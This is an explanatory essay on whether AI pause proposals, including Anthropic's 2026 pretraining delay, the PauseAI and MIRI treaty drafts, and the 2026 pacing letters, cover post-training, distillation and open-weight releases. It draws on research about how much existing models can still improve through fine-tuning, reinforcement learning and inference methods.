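# Extending an AI Pause to Open-Weight Releases, Fine-Tuning and Distillation

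## What a pause on frontier training leaves free

An AI pause is a halt, by law or by choice, to the development of more capable artificial intelligence, either for a set time or until developers can meet some standard of safety. Most proposals concern the training of frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date. In late 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began something close to a small pause of its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January 2027, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making a model.

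Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the decision in an essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the relevant paragraph. In that paragraph, Amodei said Anthropic mainly wanted time to better secure the next model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and to improve its alignment (roughly, how reliably it acts as its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. The company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

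The announcement concerns pretraining alone. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists other steps the company took around the same time. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to safety and security work. It held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, had improved. It limited internal use of one frontier model while testing continued. It will not use any model that advances the frontier for research into better models for 14 days after training it.

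These measures do not include a stop to post-training, the later training that turns a raw pretrained model into a product. Rojas also pointed to a footnote in which Amodei wrote that smaller-scale internal research and development continues, and that it will let Anthropic "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Such work could include post-training. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend the time and computing power on post-training it, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic used the announcement so cynically. Neither had inside knowledge. The most likely reading is that post-training continues with fewer people assigned to it.

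### How developers make and spread a model

A language model consists of its weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. Pretraining starts from random weights. The program reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and ways of solving problems, but the model still does little more than continue whatever text a user gives it.

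Post-training covers all changes to the weights after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checking program or a second model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can post-train the same pretrained model many times, even months after pretraining ended.

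Running a model without changing its weights is called inference. Better prompts, access to tools or longer reasoning can get more out of the same weights, which researchers call elicitation. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed out that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, while the major companies were turning to reasoning at inference time. Caputo also saw growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". That now seems less likely, since Amodei calls a six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial", which suggests that the stage still matters. But Caputo's warning about rules that cover only pretraining still holds, as Amodei's footnote about making up lost time illustrates in a small way.

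The usual measure of a training run is its number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual steps of arithmetic that the chips perform. For the common type of language model a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The factor of 6 reflects about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four more to work out how each weight should change. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these N is the number in use.) A model with a trillion weights therefore reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. A model a tenth of that size reaches the same total after ten times as much text. In hardware terms, 10²⁵ FLOP is roughly three months of work for 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if the chips run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed.

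FLOP appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data. But it measures only the computation used in training, so two models with the same FLOP can differ a great deal in ability if one developer had better algorithms or better data.

Once a model exists, its developer chooses how others may use it. A closed model stays on the developer's own servers, and customers send it questions and get answers but never hold the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, including in ways its developer would not have allowed.

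Ability can spread from one model to another without a transfer of weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, the teacher might write solutions to a million programming problems, and the student learns to produce similar ones. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. A competitor can also distil a developer's model if it can buy or otherwise get enough of that model's answers.

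### Three activities outside a frontier-only pause

A frontier-only pause stops training beyond the current frontier but allows other training and all releases. Developers could still improve the models they already have, train new models on the outputs of existing ones, and publish weights.

Improving an existing model is the most obvious activity that a pause on frontier training leaves free, since every AI company already does this between pretraining runs. The company has already paid for the pretraining, and a pause on new runs would free chips and staff for more reinforcement learning on the old model. Whether that work counts as training "beyond the frontier" depends on how the rule is drafted. A rule that limits only the size of new pretraining runs would not cover post-training, however much it improved the model.

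Distillation falls outside the pause for a different reason. The student model's training run can be far smaller than the teacher's because the student learns from worked answers rather than from raw text alone. A cap on the size of training runs could therefore leave the student's run unrestricted, even when the teacher is a frontier model and training a larger one would be illegal.

Unlike fine-tuning and distillation, publishing the weights of a finished closed model requires no training, so a rule that limits training FLOP would not cover it. The weights are already stored as files on the company's servers. An employee with the right permissions could upload them in an afternoon, and anyone with enough hardware could then run and alter the model. The company could not undo the release, because it cannot delete other people's copies.

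The activities also build on one another. Under a pause on training beyond the frontier, a leading company could continue reinforcement learning on its best closed model. A smaller company could buy access to the improved model, train a student model on its answers and publish the student's weights. Thousands of strangers could then fine-tune the student. Some dangerous ability might well pass from the first model to the fine-tuned versions without anyone starting a training run larger than those of the year before.

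An extended pause stops frontier training and also restricts post-training, distillation or open-weight release. A release halt is the part of an extended pause that would forbid publishing further weights, altogether or above some level of capability. Stopping frontier training does not automatically impose any of these extra restrictions, so each needs its own rule, with its own drawbacks.

### What the main proposals cover

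The best-known call for a pause is "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no such pause followed. The proposal would have let work on existing systems continue. The letter asked developers to redirect their research towards making those systems safer, more accurate and more transparent, and much of that work would in practice be post-training.

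PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed a treaty based on the same idea, with an international agency to enforce it. States would permit the training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 only if developers could guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² weights, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4. Deployments would also need the agency's approval, as would new training runs for models above a suggested threshold of a billion weights.

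No rule in the proposal names fine-tuning, distillation or open weights. Its capability test would still apply to a small distilled model that outperformed GPT-4, regardless of its training FLOP. Publishing weights would need the agency's approval if it counted as deployment, but PauseAI does not say whether it does. For the longer term, PauseAI suggests limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and some improvements to how models run, because those improvements could change what people can do with existing models.

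The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, signatories would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, set a lower limit for post-training, and restrict research into methods that make training much more efficient. The full agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is meant to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe. The summary has no provision that names distillation, but the FLOP limits would apply to training a student model. It also has no provision on publishing weights, apart from a general prohibition on developing or deploying superintelligence.

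In 2026 the vocabulary shifted from pausing to "pacing". On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 of them eventually signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quoted its central request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The think tank IFP divided the signatories' case into three claims: AI companies are close to fully automating their own research, this would bring serious risks, and an option to slow it down would help. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories were requesting mechanisms governments could use later. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so the letter contains no rule about pretraining or anything else.

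What such a mechanism would restrict depends on how pacing is defined. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence within a jurisdiction. This definition would cover a developer who crossed that level through post-training or distillation as well as one who pretrained a giant new model. It would not cover publishing an existing model, because publishing doesn't create a new AI.

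Amodei does not support a pause, although he signed the July letter and many readers took his two later essays as support for one. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". It argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The crux is the claim about safety, and Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that claim was false. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replied that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful operations can make the risk acceptable. It also called the safety standard that Anthropic hopes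 its competitors will adopt "woefully inadequate".

The legislation Amodei outlined in November rests on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems improving AI systems, and pacing of the frontier. Constantin reported that companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The plan also includes a power to block training or deployment when a model reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This power would apply to particular models, and a company that met the conditions could carry on.

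The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the controls apply during both training and deployment and extend to cyber, biological and chemical risks. The four layers do not include a cap on training or a halt to releases.

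| Proposal | Pretraining | Post-training | Distillation | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (2023) | Six-month halt above GPT-4 level | No separate limit; support for work to make existing systems safer | No rule | No rule |
| PauseAI proposal (2024) | Ban above GPT-4 level without a safety guarantee | No rule by name; capability test applies | No rule by name; capability test applies | Approval for deployment; no rule naming open weights |
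| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above a lower FLOP limit | No rule by name in the summary; FLOP limits apply | Ban on deploying superintelligence; no rule on weights in the summary |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Request for tools to slow automated AI development; no limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Controls and audits; no cap | Controls and audits during training; no cap | Not among the four layers | Controls and audits on deployment; open weights not among the four layers |
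| Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Risk assessment; power to block at capability thresholds | Power to block "training" at the thresholds | Not one of the five named principles | Power to block deployment at the thresholds; open weights not one of the five named principles |

Rules based on capability cover more of the table's rows than rules based on FLOP, because any kind of training can push a model past a capability threshold. But somebody has to measure capability, often before the training that would reveal it. PauseAI warns against relying entirely on model evaluations, and its proposal combines a capability test with limits on size and FLOP. A rule on "deployment" might or might not apply to open weights. A company can withdraw a model it runs for customers when an inspector objects, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published. A drafter who wanted "deployment" to cover both cases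 would have to define it carefully.

### A cap at the frontier and a low absolute cap

Which developers can catch up with others depends on where a pause sets its limit. A cap at the current frontier lets developers train models up to the level of the strongest existing ones, but not beyond it. A low absolute cap is fixed well below that level, so nobody may train another model on the scale of the strongest ones.

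Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's best model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and a follower's best took 10²⁶. Under a cap of 10²⁷, the leader cannot use more compute for a training run than it already has, but the follower can train a model with ten times the compute of its last and catch up as fast as it can find the chips and data. Under a cap of 10²⁴, neither may start a run anywhere near the size of its last one. Both keep their existing models, and the follower has no lawful way to close the gap through pretraining.

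How quickly a cap at the frontier would erode the leaders' position depends on how far ahead they are. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym posted, Amodei said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a one-year pause at the frontier could end with several more developers at the cap. Anthropic's six-week delay has a similar but smaller effect. It binds only Anthropic, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models that Amodei described. Anthropic loses less than that to the extent that its other research makes up the time.

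A limit set at the frontier can also become a low absolute cap without any change in its wording. The 2023 letter drew its line at GPT-4, which was then the frontier, and PauseAI kept the same line in October 2024. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A state that adopted PauseAI's figure now would be imposing a low absolute cap. MIRI's own limit, a tenth of PauseAI's, was already low when it was published.

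Even a low cap holds back followers only while a given amount of FLOP yields roughly the same capability. Better algorithms would let developers do more under the same cap, and might in time bring frontier capabilities below it. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less. MIRI gives algorithmic progress as its reason for restricting research as well as training, and for the same reason its draft provides for a technical body that can revise the limits.

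The three activities that a frontier-only pause leaves free matter under both kinds of cap, but for different reasons. Under a cap at the frontier, followers may close the gap through their own pretraining, and distillation or published weights would mainly make this cheaper and quicker. Under a low absolute cap, distillation and published weights would be almost the only ways left for followers to obtain frontier abilities, and a single company could undo much of the cap's effect by publishing the weights of a model from before the cap. Post-training is also a problem under a low cap, because the strongest existing models already exceed it and their owners could keep improving them unless a rule restricted post-training.

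## How much an existing model can still improve

Existing models could still become more capable during a freeze on pretraining. How much a pretrained model can improve depends on the method, the task and the quality of the pretraining. The gains are largest in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers.

### What each method takes and what it costs

Fine-tuning works like pretraining, except that the model reads a prompt and predicts the tokens of a chosen answer instead of text in general. People or other models can write the answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model, which is a form of distillation. After this fine-tuning, the Gemma model got worse on every kind of task outside its training domain.

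Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check answers, but no worked solutions. In the same study, Cheng and colleagues trained both models on 48,000 mathematics problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. A correct attempt scored 1 and a wrong one 0, and the algorithm compared each score with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 were correct, the average was 0.25, so correct attempts scored 0.75 above it and wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm then adjusted the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts failed, every score equaled the average and the model learned nothing from the problem.

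Reinforcement learning takes more compute than fine-tuning because the model has to write thousands of long attempts per step. Its share of training compute has grown quickly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining (Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*).

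To elicit better answers, a user can put solved examples in the prompt, ask the model to reason step by step, or let it write ten times as much before it answers. A developer can also write a program, known as a scaffold, that splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their work. The "Contemplating" mode of Meta's Muse Spark model runs several copies in parallel, with no new weights. In that mode, it scored 58 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Elicitation requires no training, but the user pays for the extra computation every time.

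### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such different methods by converting their benefits into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. For a model pretrained with compute C, the gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the improved model's score.

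Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning therefore improved Toolformer's results on those tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and it used only about 0.1 per cent of the model's pretraining compute.

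| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of pretraining | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | About 5 in science; over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | 1 |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
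| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test; lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffold for a coding agent | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |

Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated were above a factor of 5, and many were above 20. They ran no experiments and worked from published scores, which often allowed them to estimate only a lower bound. The gains also depend heavily on the test. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, gained a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions but nothing on many other language tests. More pretraining tends to improve performance on all kinds of tests, so a gain of 20 on one test is worth much less than 20 times the pretraining.

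These estimates predate reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10, although the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20 per cent more compute to train. Ord estimates that each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. A tenfold gain is half such a jump in orders of magnitude, but only on the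 tests that benefit.

The estimate is rough, partly because outsiders have to guess which models share a base. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI later found that several capability measures began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but warned that the speed-up may be weaker where answers are hard to check.

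### Where reinforcement learning flattens

Khatri and colleagues made the most thorough measurements of how scores grow with reinforcement learning, spending more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mainly a model of 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of the training. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

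Here R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to one of the fitted values, the model has made 10 per cent of the possible gain at a third of C_mid, 90 per cent at three times C_mid, and 99 per cent at ten times, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

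To test the formula's predictions, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then trained for another 50,000. The later scores fell close to the predicted curve. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 61 per cent, while other common recipes levelled off lower. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Letting the model reason at greater length during training also raised the ceiling. A company that had reached the ceiling of one recipe could therefore still make progress during a pretraining pause by finding a better one.

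Gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the pretrained model. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this link in chess, where they could control everything the models had seen. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with more pretraining finished higher and improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-weight model they trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that a freeze on pretraining would limit later gains, though the chess and mathematics models are tiny by frontier standards.

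Some training runs have not visibly plateaued. Meta reported that Muse Spark's success rate grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, including on tasks outside the training set. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs and could hardly tell the two apart. When they continued to step 350, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but the run on mathematics and code began to flatten. A developer or regulator who saw only the early part of a run could not reliably say how much more the model would improve.

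Ord is more pessimistic about how much compute further gains will take. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that 100 times more reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33 to 66 per cent. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Achieving that larger rise through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more of it. Ord estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more. Large increases were practical while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget, but Ord concluded in November 2025 that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over.

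If Ord is right, using the chips freed up by a pretraining pause for reinforcement learning would not improve models very much. A developer that splits its compute evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning would only double its reinforcement learning compute by moving everything there. At Ord's rate of roughly 15 points per tenfold increase, doubling would add 4 or 5 points on a test like AIME.

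Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's rate was estimated from a few points on charts without numbered axes, and that methods have probably improved a great deal since o1. It cited Khatri and colleagues, whose best recipe improved more than twice as fast as an older one on comparable tests. That comparison used much less compute than OpenAI does, so the result may not hold at OpenAI's scale. Ord's diminishing returns are probably real, but the 10,000 figure is too uncertain to plan a pause around.

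### Scores before and after further training

Developers rarely say which of their models share a pretrained base, but Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is an exception. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the base of its Composer 2 model. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of text, mostly code, then fine-tuned it briefly, and then ran reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

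Grok 4.6 is a less certain case because xAI does not state that it shares a base with Grok 4.5. xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5 had, new fine-tuning examples that Grok 4.5 helped produce, and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. A shared base is plausible, since xAI mentions no new pretraining run and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that the models came out only a month apart.

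| Models | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 56 | 61 |
| Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 | DeepSWE | 54% | 65.9% |
| Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 | Terminal-Bench v3.0 | 15.7% | 26% |

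Composer 2's largest gain is on CursorBench, which uses tasks from Cursor's own engineers. Cursor also trained the model with the same tools it uses in the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, most of the gain may come from the test conditions. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 per cent in Cursor's setup, but its own developer reported 73.0 per cent, almost level with Composer 2. The gain on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, is better supported, since Kimi's developer reported only 50.8 per cent.

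Even with that discount, Composer 2 came close to the best closed models of March 2026 on coding, although Cursor built it on a base model that another developer had pretrained. Thomson Reuters makes the broader claim, based on its own assessment, that its further training of open-weight models brought improvements comparable to several successive generations of models. The results for Composer 2 and Grok 4.6 don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because both developers first continued pretraining their models on more text. In a smaller experiment with a Qwen model, Cursor found that more continued pretraining led to better results from reinforcement learning. A pause that strictly froze pretraining would also need a rule for continued pretraining.

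### New abilities or more reliable ones

When reinforcement learning raises a model's score, the model may have learned to do something new, or it may do more often what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before training has a pass@1 of 0.1 per cent on it, but a pass@1024 of about 64 per cent. If training then raises its pass@1, one can argue that the model already had the ability.

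In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning on several mathematics benchmarks. The versions with reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models caught up and then did better. These results suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but loses some rare solutions. One reason to expect this is that the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails.

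In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, because a model with hundreds of attempts at a problem can reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models outperformed the base models at every k.

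A different argument for new abilities concerns problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves a model on small tasks it can already solve, and that the model can then chain them into solutions it never produced before. For example, if a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the task about 60 per cent of the time. To a user, this looks like a new ability, even though the model has only become more reliable at each step.

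More recent experiments found both effects. On easy puzzles in the chess study, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent but also strengthened some wrong ones. The models' pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest. Cursor and Meta, by contrast, both reported that success over repeated attempts rose along with the average. Both companies took these measurements themselves, on their own tasks, but their models were far larger than those in the chess study.

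Cheng and colleagues went furthest in explaining the conflict. In their experiments, reinforcement learning usually lowered pass@1024 on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the pretrained Qwen model rarely succeeded, it raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. They also compared the Qwen model's strategies on 240 problems before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per problem, but 12.7 per cent of its answers followed a strategy that was missing from the pretrained model's 16 attempts at the same problem. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy was new, and Cheng and colleagues proved that a change in how often a model uses its existing strategies could produce both the rises and the falls in pass@1024.

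How much a pause achieves by banning reinforcement learning depends on whether people could get the same result without training. If a pretrained model finds a solution once in a thousand attempts and a program can recognise it, a user with enough chips can run the model a thousand times and keep the solution that works. A ban would then make the ability take more compute to use, but wouldn't remove it. Repetition helps much less when nobody can easily check the answer or when the task takes hundreds of consecutive steps, so a ban would hold back more in those cases. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has let models do some long tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

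### Gains without training

A rule against post-training could stop fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including training a second model to judge answers. It could not stop better prompts, new scaffolds, repeated attempts or longer reasoning, because these leave the weights unchanged. Davidson and colleagues report that methods that need no training gave gains of about the same size as those that do, but with higher inference costs for users.

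In reasoning models, gains from training are hard to separate from gains from longer reasoning. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it assumed to be the same base model with added reasoning training. It found that each source contributed about half of the gain, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. Ord used the same data but held the length of the reasoning fixed, and found that training made only a small difference and that most of the gain came from reasoning about 30 times longer. Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the effect of longer output as a gain from training, because Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 even with extended thinking switched off.

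Ord also notes that the model could make good use of the extra length only after reinforcement learning. A ban in early 2024 would therefore have held back both parts of the gain. The leading models have now had that training, and a ban today would still let their owners run them for longer.

How much they would gain depends on the price of inference. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Some of the decline comes from training smaller models to match larger ones and training models to reason more briefly. An extended pause could stop both kinds of training. Some also comes from cheaper chips and faster software for running models, which would keep lowering the cost of running existing models for longer even if all training stopped.

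## Limits on post-training and how they would be counted

A limit on post-training has to distinguish a company's small adjustment to a customer-service model from months of reinforcement learning on a frontier model. MIRI's draft treaty does this by capping the FLOP used, and the cap is stricter for further training of an existing model than for training a new one.

### The training rules in the MIRI draft

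The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The paper's definition of a training run covers any computational process that optimises a model's weights, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not prompting or other elicitation.

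| Size of the run | New model in pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report and approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Developers would count the operations they performed or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. They could not lower the total by switching to less precise arithmetic, in which a chip performs simpler operations but more of them per second.

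Before a training run above 10²² FLOP starts, the government responsible must report it to the treaty's technical agency. The report includes all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing at the site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. During training, the agency can request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. It can halt the run if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour.

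The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI describes a list that would admit algorithms from before the agreement and exclude later ones. For post-training, the list could matter as much as the FLOP limit. Khatri and colleagues found that a better reinforcement learning recipe can raise the level at which scores flatten. The list would stop developers from using a newly discovered recipe in any run above 10²² FLOP. The training rules would still allow it in smaller runs, although the treaty separately restricts research into such methods.

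The agency may make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Some exceptions could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such exceptions are better suited to a model that only steers a car than to a general language model with extra medical training, because the language model keeps its other abilities. If hospitals could post-train a general language model without the usual cap, inspectors would need to check whether its other abilities had also improved.

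The director-general can change any of the thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approves it.

MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps all three thresholds and the approval by American and Chinese inspectors. It omits the approved list, probably because it is heavily shortened rather than because MIRI has dropped the list. Another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same FLOP limits but no approved list in its training article. It also lets a developer proceed if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a run cannot start until both countries' inspectors have signed, so a slow or hostile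 inspector could block a harmless project indefinitely.

### Why training an old model counts as post-training

The draft defines post-training to include any training on a model created before the agreement takes effect. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP per run therefore covers continued pretraining, which was Cursor's first step in turning Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2. Without this definition, a company with a model that had taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain could resume pretraining on new text and use almost 10²⁴ FLOP more.

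The lower figure reflects how many strong models already exist. Scher and colleagues estimated that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have open weights, so a treaty could not realistically stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think it could still stop people from heavily modifying them.

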